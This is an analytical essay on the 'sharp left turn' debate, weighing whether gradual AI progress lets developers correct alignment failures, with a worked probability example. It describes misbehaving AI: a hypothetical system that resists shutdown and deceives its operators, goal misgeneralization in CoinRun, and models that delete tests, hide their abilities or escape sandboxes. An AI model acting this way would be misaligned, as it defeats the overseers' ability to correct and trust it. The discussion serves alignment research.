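# The argument that gradual AI progress lets developers correct alignment failures before a sharp left turn

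## What the sharp left turn predicts

The sharp left turn is a predicted point in the development of artificial intelligence (AI) when a system's abilities extend far beyond its training but its alignment, the degree to which it pursues what its developers intend, does not. *A central AI alignment problem*, a 2022 essay by Nate Soares, introduced the name. Soares belongs to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers have long argued that smarter-than-human AI would by default be catastrophic. People who expect the turn think that a laboratory could train a well-behaved system and find that, as it grew more capable, it became dangerous and its developers could no longer control it.

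Critics of this prediction argue that if each new AI model is only a little more capable than the last, an alignment failure will first appear in a mild form, in a system too weak to do great harm, and developers can correct it before they build the next model. The prediction has several parts, and this argument bears on some of them much more than on others.

### Four terms and a coin

The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines capabilities as the tasks a system can perform and how competently it performs them under given conditions. A program that accurately translates a German contract into English has a translation capability. Alignment concerns what a system does with its capabilities. Suppose a programmer asks two AI assistants to fix a program that fails its tests, and one repairs the fault while the other deletes the tests. The two may be equally good at programming,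 but only the first is aligned with the request.

Generalization is the extent to which what a model learned in training holds in situations unlike those it was trained on. A model trained to add two-digit numbers has generalized if it also adds seven-digit numbers correctly. A distribution shift is a change from the situations a system was trained on to different ones. For example, a driving system trained on Californian roads undergoes a distribution shift in its first Norwegian snowstorm.

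The same shift can affect an AI's abilities and goals differently. The standard illustration is a video game called CoinRun. Researchers trained AI agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then tested them on levels where it was placed randomly. According to *Institutional AI* (2026), the agents still cleared the obstacles competently but ignored the coin and headed for the end of the level. Their skill had generalized, but the goal they had learned was "go right", which was indistinguishable from "get the coin" during training. Language models do this too. Gopher, an early language model, learned to ask questions before evaluating an algebraic expression, and kept asking even when the expression had no unknowns to ask about.

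*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) states this more exactly. A level is "distinguishing" if the intended goal and the substitute goal require different behaviour on it. The share of such levels is α in training and β in deployment, with 0 ≤ α < β ≤ 1. The researchers worry about the case where α is very close to zero and β is very close to one. Training then contains almost nothing that would favour the intended goal over the substitute, but most levels in deployment are distinguishing.

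It is still hard to predict how a trained disposition will generalize in current models. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) induced 24 traits, such as cooperation and power-seeking, one at a time in three language models and measured how the other traits changed. When they induced a trait by training on example answers, the best predictor of the side effects was the result of the same training on a different model, with a rank correlation of 0.71. Forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5, a far stronger model, reached about 0.35. One side effect of training for cooperation was that the models became more willing to comply with harmful requests. None of these experiments made a model much more capable, however, so they are evidence about how unpredictable generalization is, but not about what a leap in capability would do.

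### The OpenMind story

Soares guesses that a team will at some point build a system that generalizes very well outside its training. It would master fields like physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the whole world more or less on its own. Nobody would need to train it for its most impressive feats. He points out that humans landed on the moon without first going through generations of selection for rocket engineering.

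He illustrates the problem with an invented company, OpenMind. Its staff train AI systems in video games and simulations, and find that the systems readily pursue objectives described in English. As practice for shutdown, the staff train the systems to let certain characters remove them from a game. They also train the systems not to strip-mine the landscape in Minecraft, hoping to instill a general habit of low impact. When given moral dilemmas, the systems learn the right answers as easily as anything else. The staff conclude that alignment was easy and that they got lucky.

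Then one system goes through a sharp left turn. Its abilities improve quickly in areas far from the games, and only some of what OpenMind trained into it survives. The staff had corrected its tendency to convince itself that bad situations were unlikely, and that correction lasts. They had also trained it to accept shutdown, but it now tries to avoid being switched off and deceives its operators when that helps.

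Much of the argument depends on the difference between those two corrections. An accurate view of danger helps a system pursue any goal, but accepting shutdown interferes with nearly any goal, so a system that has become good at achieving its goals has a reason to stop accepting it.

Researchers call a system "corrigible" if it lets people correct it or turn it off. Soares thinks the sharp left turn would destroy both corrigibility and the developers' ability to direct the system toward an objective they choose. He borrows a test of both, in which developers must get an AI to put two strawberries on a plate, identical down to the level of cells, and then do nothing else. Copying cells takes enormous ability. Producing the strawberries rather than something else would show that the developers can direct the system, and stopping afterward would show that it is corrigible (or very well aligned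 with a human sense of inaction). OpenMind's systems were directable and corrigible only when they were far from able to copy a strawberry.

### Why skills would travel further than goals

Soares's explanation is that training on many different problems pushes a system towards the same general skills of thinking accurately and usefully. He compares these skills to arithmetic, where a few simple laws explain countless separate facts about sharing out bags of apples. He therefore describes good capabilities as an "attractor well", meaning that many paths lead to them. But the well leaves open what the system uses its skills for, and nothing comparable pushes it towards the goals its developers intended.

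Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, makes the same case in *AGI ruin*, MIRI's numbered list of reasons to expect disaster from artificial general intelligence (AGI): "Capabilities generalize further than alignment once capabilities start to generalize far." He goes into more detail about feedback. When a system has a false belief, its predictions fail, which gives the training process something to correct. But a wrong goal produces no such failures as long as it recommends the same behaviour as the right goal in every case the developers test, as it did for the coin-seeking agents on their training levels.

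Yudkowsky argues that developers cannot train a system on the dangerous cases by letting it try to kill its operators and marking the attempt as wrong. They have to train it at a safe level of ability and rely on the training still working at a dangerous one. He regards a large rise in intelligence as itself a drastic distribution shift, since it opens up options that the weaker system never had. He also thinks that corrigibility conflicts with the skills that generalize. Training for it is like teaching a system that is good at arithmetic to answer 555 when asked for 222 plus 222. The training may work on familiar problems, but will very probably fail on new ones.

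*Sharp Left Turn*, a reader's review of Soares's essay, describes what might happen inside the network. Early in training, a neural network may be a loose collection of rules of thumb that roughly serve some goals. Each training step adjusts the network towards whatever scores better, and a more unified, more goal-directed network may well score better. The adjustment does nothing to preserve the goals that the old collection served, which the new network may store quite differently. The reviewer admits that they haven't worked on the problem and don't understand it well, and the review contains no experiment. Like the attractor well, this is a hypothesis about training, and some people hold the reverse, that alignment generalizes further than capabilities. Steven Byrnes's *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025) presents both cases and traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions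 about how closely people will supervise the AI.

Soares and Yudkowsky both cite human evolution as a real example. Natural selection favoured inclusive genetic fitness, which is success at passing on one's genes, directly and through relatives. Apes ate because they were hungry and mated because it felt good. Both habits served genetic fitness, though no ape could have reasoned about it. Humans eventually could, but they did not begin to eat and have sex for the sake of their genes. Soares observes that they invented condoms instead, and that they would fight anyone who tried to take away their enjoyment of good food. He adds that clever people are often eager to make their beliefs more accurate, but not to replace their appetites with calculations about offspring.

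In this analogy, natural selection corresponds to the training process, genetic fitness to the developers' objective, human intelligence to the leap in ability, and contraception to the alignment failure. Yudkowsky places the failure late in a 50,000-year rise, after the arrival of farming some 40,000 years in. He says it came during a burst of technology that was very fast by the standards of natural selection, when many of the conditions that had kept human behaviour in line with genetic fitness failed at about the same time. He expects a sharp gain in AI ability to break several safeguards together in the same way.

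### What the prediction does not need

The sharp left turn, as Soares describes it, requires only an AI with intelligence general enough to be dangerous, of the kind that humans have and chimpanzees lack. He allows that the turn could happen through recursive self-improvement, in which an AI rewrites its own code and each version designs a better successor, but he does not consider this necessary. Humans outstrip the other animals even though they have neither the understanding nor the control to redesign their own minds.

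Soares considers alignment a normal problem of mastering a scientific field, not an unusually difficult one, but he thinks it is harder because people must master it before they have spent much time working with general intelligences. He is pessimistic because few people seemed to be working on the central difficulty. In a follow-up essay, he reviewed various research proposals to explain why he considered the problem neglected. His forecast is about what happens by default, without a technical solution.

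Soares had already heard an early form of the objection from gradual progress. People told him that before a small team could build a world-threatening system, some larger body such as a state would have a slightly weaker one and would use it to stop any single AI from taking control of the future. Soares again answered with evolution. Natural selection worked continuously, yet the arrival of humans broke sharply from the earlier trend. With their machines, humans far exceed every other animal in airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity. He listed the rejoinders he usually heard, including that culture gave humans their lead, and declined to argue further. This is a thin defence of the prediction, and much of the later debate is about the questions he left open.

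He expects systems to do better and better on measures of alignment before the turn, and expects these scores to create a false sense of security. He notes that chimpanzees follow human cues more readily than squirrels do, but sees no reason to think an enhanced chimpanzee would be more likely than an enhanced squirrel to give up its hunger drive once it understood genetic fitness. By the same reasoning, if a language model answers moral questions as well as it answers other questions, that is not much evidence either way.

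Soares saw that this would sound unfalsifiable. He named two things that could change his mind: a technical understanding of intelligence that undermined his model, or seeing AI systems pass certain thresholds of ability without a sharp left turn, though he could not say in advance which thresholds. He also conceded that people who are sceptical now are liable to stay sceptical until it is too late, because most of the advance warning he expects is evidence that everyone has already seen. He called this property of his model inconvenient. Since good behaviour by AI systems can hardly weaken his forecast, its support has to come from elsewhere, and the essay relies on the attractor well and the evolutionary analogy. This also puts him at odds with anyone who hopes to learn about alignment by watching how each successive model behaves.

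### Three claims, and the one that small steps threaten

Two months or so after the essay, four researchers separated the prediction into claims that people can dispute one at a time. Krakovna, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model, part 1*, list three:

1. Capabilities generalize far. A system performs well in many domains for which nobody optimized it during training.
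2. Alignment methods that worked on earlier systems fail during this transition.
3. Humans cannot intervene, either to prevent the transition or to align the system as it happens.

They make two optional additions to the first claim: that abilities in different domains all generalize at the same time, and that they do so in a sudden jump. They suggest a jump could happen if a system had been improving steadily at many skills but the lack of one skill held the rest back. Once it acquired that skill, the others would all become useful at once. For instance, a system might come to understand its own place in the world and how its training works, and start planning with that knowledge.

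Continuous progress means that no large jump in ability separates one system from the next. This would rule out the sudden jump, but the rest of the first claim doesn't depend on it, since AI could still master bioengineering gradually, over ten models. The second claim loses some of its force, because a method that works on today's model is more likely to work on one that is only slightly stronger. Small steps add up, though, and a method could work for nine of them and fail on the tenth. People who argue from gradual progress can accept this. They deny the third claim, maintaining that the method would fail visibly, while the damage is still small and developers still have time to find a replacement.

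Krakovna and colleagues describe two ways the third claim could come true. People might fail to notice the transition, because it is too fast or because they are not paying attention, or they might notice it but be unable to make enough progress on alignment in time. Small steps help most with the first problem, because each new model gives people another chance to look for the transition. They help with the second only if they also come slowly enough, and ability can rise without a single jump but still faster than anyone can fix what goes wrong. Yudkowsky would add that even smooth progress includes a first system able to kill everyone if it is misaligned, and that developers cannot learn from a failure at that point.

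## The argument from small steps, premise by premise

The idea that gradual progress would leave time to correct an AI's alignment grew out of a disagreement about economic growth. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson debated Yudkowsky on a blog. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected AI to transform the world much as farming and industry had, over decades or longer, with inventors building on one another's tools. In 2018 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano made a narrower case in his essay *Takeoff speeds*. "Takeoff" is the period in which advanced AI goes from having little influence on the world to having an overwhelming one.

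### What Christiano meant by slow

Christiano's definition of slow takeoff, which AI Impacts sets beside an older one, requires world output to double over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year means 100%. The world economy grows at about 3% a year, so even a slow takeoff would be far faster than past growth.

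The word "slow" has misled people. In Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries and a moderate one lasts months or years, so Christiano's slow takeoff could easily be moderate by Bostrom's definition. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* proposes "smooth" instead, because readers take "slow" to mean that advanced AI is far away. But Christiano thought a slow takeoff would bring large effects sooner, since weaker systems would already be changing the world.

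His basic reason was that people can usually build a slightly worse version of a machine before they can build the machine itself, and that a slightly worse AGI would be almost as useful. He put this in terms of money. Suppose a company can raise some sum to train an AGI capable of taking over the world. Six months earlier, someone could have raised half as much to train one that merely transformed the world, and collected six months of enormous profits. Investors would be unlikely to leave that opportunity alone. Chimpanzees and humans look like a counterexample, but Christiano replied that natural selection was never trying to make chimpanzees useful, whereas AI developers will be trying to make every system useful. (Quintin Pope later explained the human case by the speed at which people pass on what they learn.)

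Very little of this is about alignment. Christiano did say that a slow takeoff would give people some time to try out approaches to safety, but he thought they would have only a few years, in a rapidly changing world, and could easily waste them.

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) published Yudkowsky's passage-by-passage commentary on the essay. Yudkowsky grants that every powerful system will have a precursor, but denies that a precursor with 95% of the technology must have close to 95% of the effect, or even 10%. One of his examples is a nuclear chain reaction, which depends on how many further fissions each fission causes on average. At an average of 0.999, the reaction shrinks by a factor of about 22,000 over 10,000 rounds, while at 1.001 it grows by about the same factor, though the two reactors are nearly identical. He notes that the world's first reactor was almost critical an hour before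 it went critical, but this didn't help anyone who wanted a milder version first.

This objection shows that "small steps" can refer to different quantities. Christiano's definition measures effects on the economy, but a correction argument requires small steps in what a system can do, particularly in how much harm it could do if misaligned. Smooth growth in spending, computing power or even test scores is only evidence that those steps are small.

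### Training without a leap

In June 2022, Christiano answered *AGI ruin* with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. On the sharp left turn, he argues that no foreseeable way of building AI requires alignment to survive the drastic shift in intelligence that Yudkowsky described, because developers will keep training their systems as intelligence gradually rises.

In Soares's story, the staff of OpenMind taught an AI to accept shutdown in video games, then relied on that training in a far more capable system. In Christiano's picture, they would repeat the training at each level of capability in between. Each round would start with a system only slightly different from the one they had last corrected, so a correction would have to last only until the next round.

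Christiano also prefers to compare AI development to animal breeding rather than natural selection, because a breeder can look at the results and change course. He thinks that if people had been actively breeding humans for friendliness and corrigibility, the result would quite likely be friendly and corrigible across the present range of human ability. If the smartest of the currently friendly humans had carefully run the programme throughout, it would plausibly break down only at a level very far beyond that range. He offers this tentatively and still expects the breeding to fail at some level of ability, which leaves open whether dangerous AI would be below or above that level.

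Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagree about the first critical try, meaning the first use of a system able to take control irreversibly if it is misaligned. Christiano agrees that developers have to get this right, but he accuses Yudkowsky of wrongly concluding that they can learn nothing useful from earlier failures. He argues that researchers already have toy models of alignment failure, and standards for understanding a network's inner workings that they cannot yet meet, so they can run experiments to see what helps and can even study deception in advance. He also doubts that a system could hide its abilities for long while its developers were constantly training it to do impressive things, since training would select against systems that held back. He expects AI to help with alignment research, at first in small ways, well before it is catastrophically dangerous.

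Christiano describes his disagreements as "mostly stated without argument", and that is true of the claim about continuous training, which he makes in a few sentences. The claim is about how developers will probably build AI, so a change in training methods could make it false.

In his list of agreements, Christiano concedes that people usually solve technical problems by fixing failures, but that they will probably be able to build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so "reality won't 'force us' to solve alignment until it's too late." An aircraft manufacturer has to find out why its planes crash if it wants to sell more of them, whereas an AI company may have no trouble selling a slightly misaligned model. Christiano concludes that this makes the scientific problem only a little harder but the institutional problem vastly harder. Developers could learn from experiments, but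 nothing obliges them to run the right ones or to wait for the results. He adds that the world could go from being heavily affected by AI to being unrecognizable within years, or possibly months.

### Ten per cent at a time

A reader's comment on Byrnes's *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* contains a simpler version of the argument. The commenter writes that if each model is only 10% more capable than the last, there is good reason to think alignment techniques that work on one will also work on the next. Developers can learn from each generation and add whatever was missing to the training data or to the written rules for the model's behaviour.

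The commenter expects small steps because large ones take much more computing power, and cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that the computing power needed for a model's initial training rises as the 20th power of the desired accuracy. A 10% gain in accuracy would then take about 6.7 times as much computing power (1.1^20). Better algorithms could make progress faster. The commenter says that recursive self-improvement in particular could invalidate the argument, and wishes such self-improvement were banned.

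Byrnes replies that this is about the wrong kind of improvement. Human brains are much the same as they were 100,000 years ago, yet humans have gone from stone tools to nuclear weapons without anyone giving them better brains or new training. Byrnes expects that some future AI will also be able to keep learning without help, and calls this change in how AI learns a sharp left turn. Such an AI could change a great deal between releases, so even if each new model were only a 10% step from the last, the AI could change by much more than that between the developers' checks.

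In a reply to another reader, Byrnes agrees that there would be no sharp left turn if every AI, at every stage, had basically the same powers, concepts and ways of thinking as its human supervisors, and if they continuously realigned it. But Byrnes calls this assumption dubious. The two sides are closer than they seem, since both accept that close supervision through small enough changes would work. Byrnes doubts that people will be able to supervise AI in that way.

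### How the laboratories use the idea

Two months after Christiano's reply, OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) described an iterative, empirical approach in which the company's researchers would try to align highly capable systems and learn from what worked. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) connects this approach to continuous progress. The company says it used to picture AGI as a single moment when AI would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. It could only practise for that moment, which is why it treated weak systems so cautiously and initially withheld its language model GPT-2. It now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and believes that the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. On this view, releasing models is part of the safety work, because real use exposes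 problems that laboratory tests miss.

*On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* quotes an earlier version of the text, in which OpenAI called the old level of caution "disproportionate" to the systems' apparent power. The current version uses "outsized" instead. OpenAI also warns that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones, a significant qualification to a strategy of learning from the current system.

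OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* says the company would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the harms began to outweigh the benefits. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* suggests that empirical safety research could help decide whether the field should slow down as it approaches recursive self-improvement.

By September 2026 its chief scientist was much more worried. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) expects the next few years to bring further jumps in capability at least as large as those of the past three years. He reports that the company is less and less able to rely on its main method of monitoring, reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. He believes that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He is concerned that a laboratory could take the next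 step before it has understood the last one, which could happen even if progress is continuous.

Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind give the most exact version in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). They base their plans on "approximate continuity", the assumption that general AI capabilities will rise fairly smoothly and predictably with computing power, research effort and data, without large jumps relative to those inputs. They place no limit on how fast capabilities rise in calendar time. If AI systems took over AI research, research effort could multiply within months. Capabilities could then rise just as sharply and still satisfy the assumption, because the inputs would have risen sharply too.

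Developers can tolerate some surprises. A model must not jump from being unable to do a task to doing it reliably. Surprises must be rare enough for developers to deal with them at reasonable expense. And a sudden gain must be confined to a narrow skill, so that the model's other weaknesses still prevent it from carrying out a complex plan. If progress met these conditions, developers could test their methods as they went along and prepare for the next few increases in scale, without needing a method that would work on an arbitrarily powerful system. For example, they could strengthen their sealed test environments before any model was able to copy itself out.

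In the DeepMind plan, Shah and colleagues say that for harms severe enough to damage humanity, developers cannot wait to see the harm happen before deciding how to prevent it, as they would in ordinary trial and error. Shah and colleagues want to extrapolate from current trends, predict which dangerous abilities are coming, and have the defences ready. They value small steps mainly because small steps make the next model predictable.

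### The five premises

A textbook by CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, illustrates the general argument with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. When people discover a jailbreak today, developers can patch it in the next version, and they could keep doing this in a slow takeoff. In a fast takeoff, they might have to find every serious vulnerability before release, because the system could become too powerful to modify safely by the time they had a fix.

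Applied to alignment, the argument needs five premises:

1. Each step in ability is small.
2. Any new alignment failure that comes with a step is survivable.
3. Developers can observe the failure before it does irreversible harm.
4. They fix it before they take the next step.
5. The correction transfers to later models, or developers can renew it for each one.

If all five premises hold at every step, developers never carry an uncorrected alignment failure into a model that could do irreversible harm because of it. *Takeoff speeds* argues at length only for the first premise. Later versions of the argument cover more of the premises, but some more thoroughly than others.

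| Premise | Christiano, 2022 | Comment on Byrnes's review | OpenAI, 2025 | Shah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small steps | Stated | Stated, as 10% per model | Stated | Stated and defined |
| Survivable | Implicit, before the first critical try | Implicit | Implicit for released models | Not assumed for severe harms |
| Observable | Stated for many failures | Stated: expects some warning | Stated: use reveals risks | Stated: tests reveal wrong assumptions |
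| Fixed in time | Possible, but nothing forces it | Stated | Stated as an aim | Uncertain; AI may have to help |
| Transfers or renewable | Renewal | Transfer | Transfer, with a caveat | Renewal, a few scales at a time |

The survivability premise gets the least explicit defence, even though nobody can learn from a failure that kills them. Proponents usually seem to assume that if the last model could not do catastrophic harm, a slightly stronger one probably can't either. This is reasonable for any single step, but it cannot hold for every step if the series eventually reaches a system that could take over the world. Christiano accepts this when he agrees that developers must get the first critical try right. By then, they need to have learned enough from earlier failures to avoid a new one.

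The fourth premise is about time. If a repair takes eight months and a new model comes out every four, developers will have built two more models before the repair is ready, however small the steps are. They could wait for the repair, but whether they would is an institutional question, and this is where Christiano's concession weakens the argument most. A company with a profitable model and an unexplained fault has a commercial reason to build the next model anyway.

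The fifth premise combines two different hopes. One is that corrections transfer, so developers can fix a fault once and the fix keeps working. The other is that developers can keep renewing corrections. Renewal relies less on generalization, because each fix needs to last only a short time, but it relies more on the people and tools that check each new model, because they must still be able to recognize the fault. Shah and colleagues observe that supervision becomes harder as a system's abilities get further ahead of its supervisor's, and they plan to use AI to help supervise AI.

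### Twenty generations

A made-up example shows how much depends on second chances to correct faults. Suppose developers build 20 generations of a model, and each generation introduces one alignment fault. They have a 0.95 probability of catching each fault and a 0.95 probability of fixing each one they catch.

The chance that they deal with any one fault at the first attempt is 0.95 × 0.95, or 0.9025. The chance that they deal with all 20 is 0.9025²⁰, or about 13%. Even developers this skilled fail to deal with about two faults on average.

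Suppose instead that the faults are survivable, so developers get two more attempts at fixing each one, independent of the first and with the same odds. Each attempt has a 0.0975 probability of missing a fault, so all three miss it with probability 0.0975³, or about 0.0009. The chance of fixing all 20 faults rises to about 98%.

Making the steps smaller would not have achieved this. If the developers spread the same 20 faults over 40 smaller generations and had one chance at each, their odds would still be 13%. In this example, small steps help only by keeping faults mild enough for developers to get another try.

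The attempts also have to be independent. Suppose instead that the developers' tests can't detect 5% of faults. The developers always notice the rest, and each attempt to fix one works with a probability of 0.95. The chance of fixing a fault on the first attempt is still 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, but further attempts don't help with the faults the tests can't detect. In the most extreme case, every fault that gets past the first attempt gets past all the others for the same reason.

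| Chances per fault | Independent | 5% of faults invisible to every test | Every attempt fails together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| 2 | 83% | 34% | 13% |
| 3 | 98% | 36% | 13% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 36% | 13% |

In the middle case, developers who get three chances will almost certainly fix every fault they know about, but on average one of the 20 faults will remain. Their records will look excellent, and the developers won't be able to use them to tell this case from the independent one.

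If the extra chances come from later generations, the newest faults get fewer of them. Suppose the 20th model is the first that could do irreversible harm. The developers then have only two chances to deal with the fault that appeared in the 19th model, and one chance to deal with the fault that appeared in the 20th. Even if all the attempts are independent, the chance of dealing with every fault in time falls from 98% to about 88%, and most of the remaining risk comes from the newest fault. The developers could avoid this by checking each model three times before using it, but three checks of the same model in the same month are less likely to be independent than checks of three different models.

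OpenAI's 2025 document describes a similar strategy of layering defences so that an accident could happen only if all of them failed. That makes an accident much less likely if the layers fail for unrelated reasons. To reduce the risk of shared blind spots in preventing misuse, Shah and colleagues recommend separating the people who attack a safeguard from those who built it. Alignment checks can also share a weakness. If several of them depend on reading a model's written reasoning, the decline that Pachocki reports would weaken them all at once.

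## Cultural accumulation as the explanation of the human case

Human evolution is the main example of gradual improvement leading to a sharp break. No generation of early humans had much better brains than the one before, yet humans went from hand axes to antibiotics in a short time by the standards of natural selection. If small improvements can lead to such a break, small steps between AI models are less reassuring than they seem.

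In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Quintin Pope attributes the human sharp left turn to a peculiarity in how animals learn and die. He argues that culture caused the leap in human ability. He also argues that human goals diverged from genetic fitness because ancestral and modern people learned from different surroundings, like the products of two separate training runs rather than one trained system in a new setting. These claims are easy to confuse, but either could be true without the other, and the evidence for the claim about ability is better.

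### What death erases

Pope starts with an ordinary animal species. The animals in each generation spend their lives learning where to find food and what to run from, and their brains together make many billions of small adjustments. This learning is lost when they die, so the next generation has to start again. Only a slight shift in the species' genes carries over, because some animals left more young than others.

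The human version has one extra step, in which people pass on some of what they know before they die. They did this first by example and teaching, and much later in writing as well. A potter's apprentice doesn't have to rediscover glazing, and may live long enough to improve on it. Pope compares this cultural accumulation to giving each new learner better training data than the last one had.

The extra step matters so much because brains learn far faster than genes change. Pope thinks that the brains of ancestral humans improved smoothly, but that this made little difference while each brain's learning was lost at death. Once some of that learning survived, progress no longer had to wait for genetic change. So on his account, humanity's abilities increased sharply without a sharp increase in what an individual brain could do. He adds that natural selection made very few changes to the brain's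 architecture while culture was making humans far more capable than their ancestors.

### A hundred thousand times faster

Pope roughly estimates that culture advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. The estimate assumes that a brain updates itself twice a second and that a generation lasts 20 years, or about 630 million seconds. One brain then makes about 1.2 billion updates per generation, while the genes go through one round of selection. If one part in 10,000 of what people learn passes into lasting culture, culture gains the equivalent of about 120,000 updates per generation.

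Of these inputs, only the 20-year generation is close to a measurement. The two updates a second are a guess that Pope calls conservative, and he gives no data for the one part in 10,000. He also treats one brain update as equal to one round of natural selection, though he suspects the brain update is worth more. Culture would still be faster than genes even if these inputs were far off. If people kept only one part in a million, culture would be about 1,200 times faster, and the two would be equal at about one part in 1.2 billion.

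Pope's figure may suit the age of printing, but it can't describe most of the human past. Parents had already learned most of what their children learn, such as how to walk and speak the local language, so passing it on adds nothing to the shared stock of knowledge. Taken literally, the figure also implies that culture adds as much in one generation as natural selection adds in 100,000 generations, or two million years. *Homo sapiens* appeared about 300,000 years ago and farming began about 12,000 years ago. If early culture had accumulated anywhere near that fast, it is hard to see why farming took some 14,000 generations to arrive. The long delay suggests that death was not the only thing holding culture back.

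Perreault (2012), in *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, compared the speeds of cultural and biological evolution. He collected 573 rates of change in the dimensions of artefacts, such as the width of arrowheads and the thickness of cooking pots, and compared them with 503 rates of change in animals' bodies. He expressed the rates in darwins. A rate in darwins is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the later size to the earlier size, divided by the time between them in millions of years.

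A simple average of such rates is misleading. Change looks faster over a short interval than over a long one, partly because reversals cancel out in the long run, so Perreault compared culture and biology over equal intervals:

| Interval | Typical change in animal bodies | Typical change in artefacts | Ratio of the rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| About a month | 1% | 1% | 1 |
| 1 year | 1.4% | 2.2% | 1.5 |
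| 1,000 years | 6% | 42% | 5.7 |

Cultural evolution is faster than biological evolution, and its lead grows with time, but it is nowhere near 100,000 times faster. Even extending Perreault's fitted lines to 100,000 years, which is a doubtful extrapolation, gives a ratio of only about 14.

This doesn't refute Pope, because he and Perreault are measuring different things. Measurements of arrowhead length, for example, would not show that people had replaced arrows with rifles. Perreault also warns that archaeologists probably miss the fastest cultural changes, since a sudden change of tools in one place looks much like the arrival of new people. His results support the direction of Pope's claim, but not its size. Checking the size would require measuring how much useful knowledge each process accumulates, which is much harder than measuring artifacts.

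### Whales, chimpanzees and beavers

Pope's essay won first prize in an AI contest run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, which prompted replies. Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, called its account of evolution somewhere between speculative and wrong. Kulveit disputes the claim that what animals learn is lost when they die. Young animals imitate their parents, a mother's hormones affect her offspring before birth, and beavers leave dams behind. In parts of a monkey's cortex, about a tenth of the neurons fire both when the monkey does something and when it watches another monkey do it. Kulveit takes this as a sign that monkeys' brains are well equipped for imitation.

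Evolution has found many ways to preserve information beyond an individual's death, so it would be odd if the most valuable one had gone unused until humans. Kulveit suspects that the channels already existed and that something else changed. It might have been symbolic language, which would let an old channel carry far more, as a modem does for an old telephone line. This matters for how sharp the transition could be, because a species might discover how to make a channel useful quite suddenly, whereas the channel itself can widen gradually.

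Pope answered that animals already pass on as much to their young as their channels can carry. A young chimpanzee gets about the same head start from its mother as she got from hers. A fixed head start raises the level of ability but does not speed up progress, which would require each generation to pass on more than it received. Kulveit disagreed, because monkeys seem able to copy much more than they do. He thought it more likely that extra copying would do them more harm than good.

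Research on animal culture supports Kulveit on the facts. *Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution* (2022) reports that observations of other species have increasingly contradicted the once-common view that only human culture is cumulative, with each change building on earlier ones. Humpback whale songs spread between groups and grow more complex over time, and chimpanzees have been learning to use tools for thousands, perhaps millions, of years, according to ASU News' *What makes human culture unique?* (2024). The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science still treats the uniqueness of human cumulative culture as debated.

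Morgan and Feldman (2024), in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, compared human culture with animal cultures and with two other kinds of inheritance: epigenetic inheritance, in which offspring inherit changes in how their genes operate, and the effects that parents have on their young. They concluded that neither accumulation nor accurate copying is unique to humans. They think human culture is unique because it "never has to stop, it just keeps going", as Morgan put it in SciTechDaily, whereas the animal systems accumulate for a while and then hit constraints that stop them.

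This is close to Pope's own defence, and it supports a modified version of his account. Animals do keep some of their learning, but only humans' stock of learning keeps growing. This also leaves Kulveit's main question open, because "open-ended" describes human culture without explaining how it became so. The human leap had a smooth cause if people gradually became able to teach one another more. If it instead took a single invention such as grammar, then a small change had an enormous effect, which is what people who expect a sharp left turn worry about.

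### Farming

A commenter on Pope's essay observed that humans seem to have made at least two leaps. They first pulled far ahead of other hominins, our extinct relatives, and after farming began, complex agricultural societies pulled far ahead of other human groups. Pope's account explains the first leap by saying that people had just started passing on what they learned. It can't explain the second the same way, because by then people had been doing this for a very long time. The commenter suspects that the explanation lies in general facts about human intelligence, in which case the human example would still be a warning.

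Another explanation requires no change in the brain. The model in *Game-Changing Innovations* shows that culture can produce abrupt shifts by itself, because some inventions change the conditions under which people make further inventions. Farming may be one such invention. It feeds more people, a larger population has more inventors, and some of them will invent better ways to farm. With different parameter values, the same model can produce smooth change, so it shows only that culture could have caused an abrupt shift in the human case.

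Some of the suddenness may be an illusion, though gaps in the record are unlikely to explain the appearance of cities. Where archaeologists have only a few scattered finds, a gradual change can look like a jump. Perreault also found that part of the apparent acceleration in the human record comes from the shorter intervals over which researchers measure recent change.

So farming is a weak objection to the idea that culture drives human progress, but a fairly good one to the idea that all the sharpness of that progress came from a single bottleneck that humans got past once. A process that builds on its own results can go through long slow periods and then speed up again. Pope accepts that this kind of feedback could make AI progress very fast, but he expects it to be less abrupt than the human leap because, he argues, AI training has no comparable reserve of wasted learning to release.

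### Is it still evidence?

Pope concludes that if people understand what caused the human leap, and that cause is absent from AI development, they have no reason to mention evolution when forecasting AI, "not for anything". He asks readers to imagine a car company whose cars sometimes explode because its owners use landmines as hubcaps. Other carmakers would learn nothing from these explosions about the safety of their own cars.

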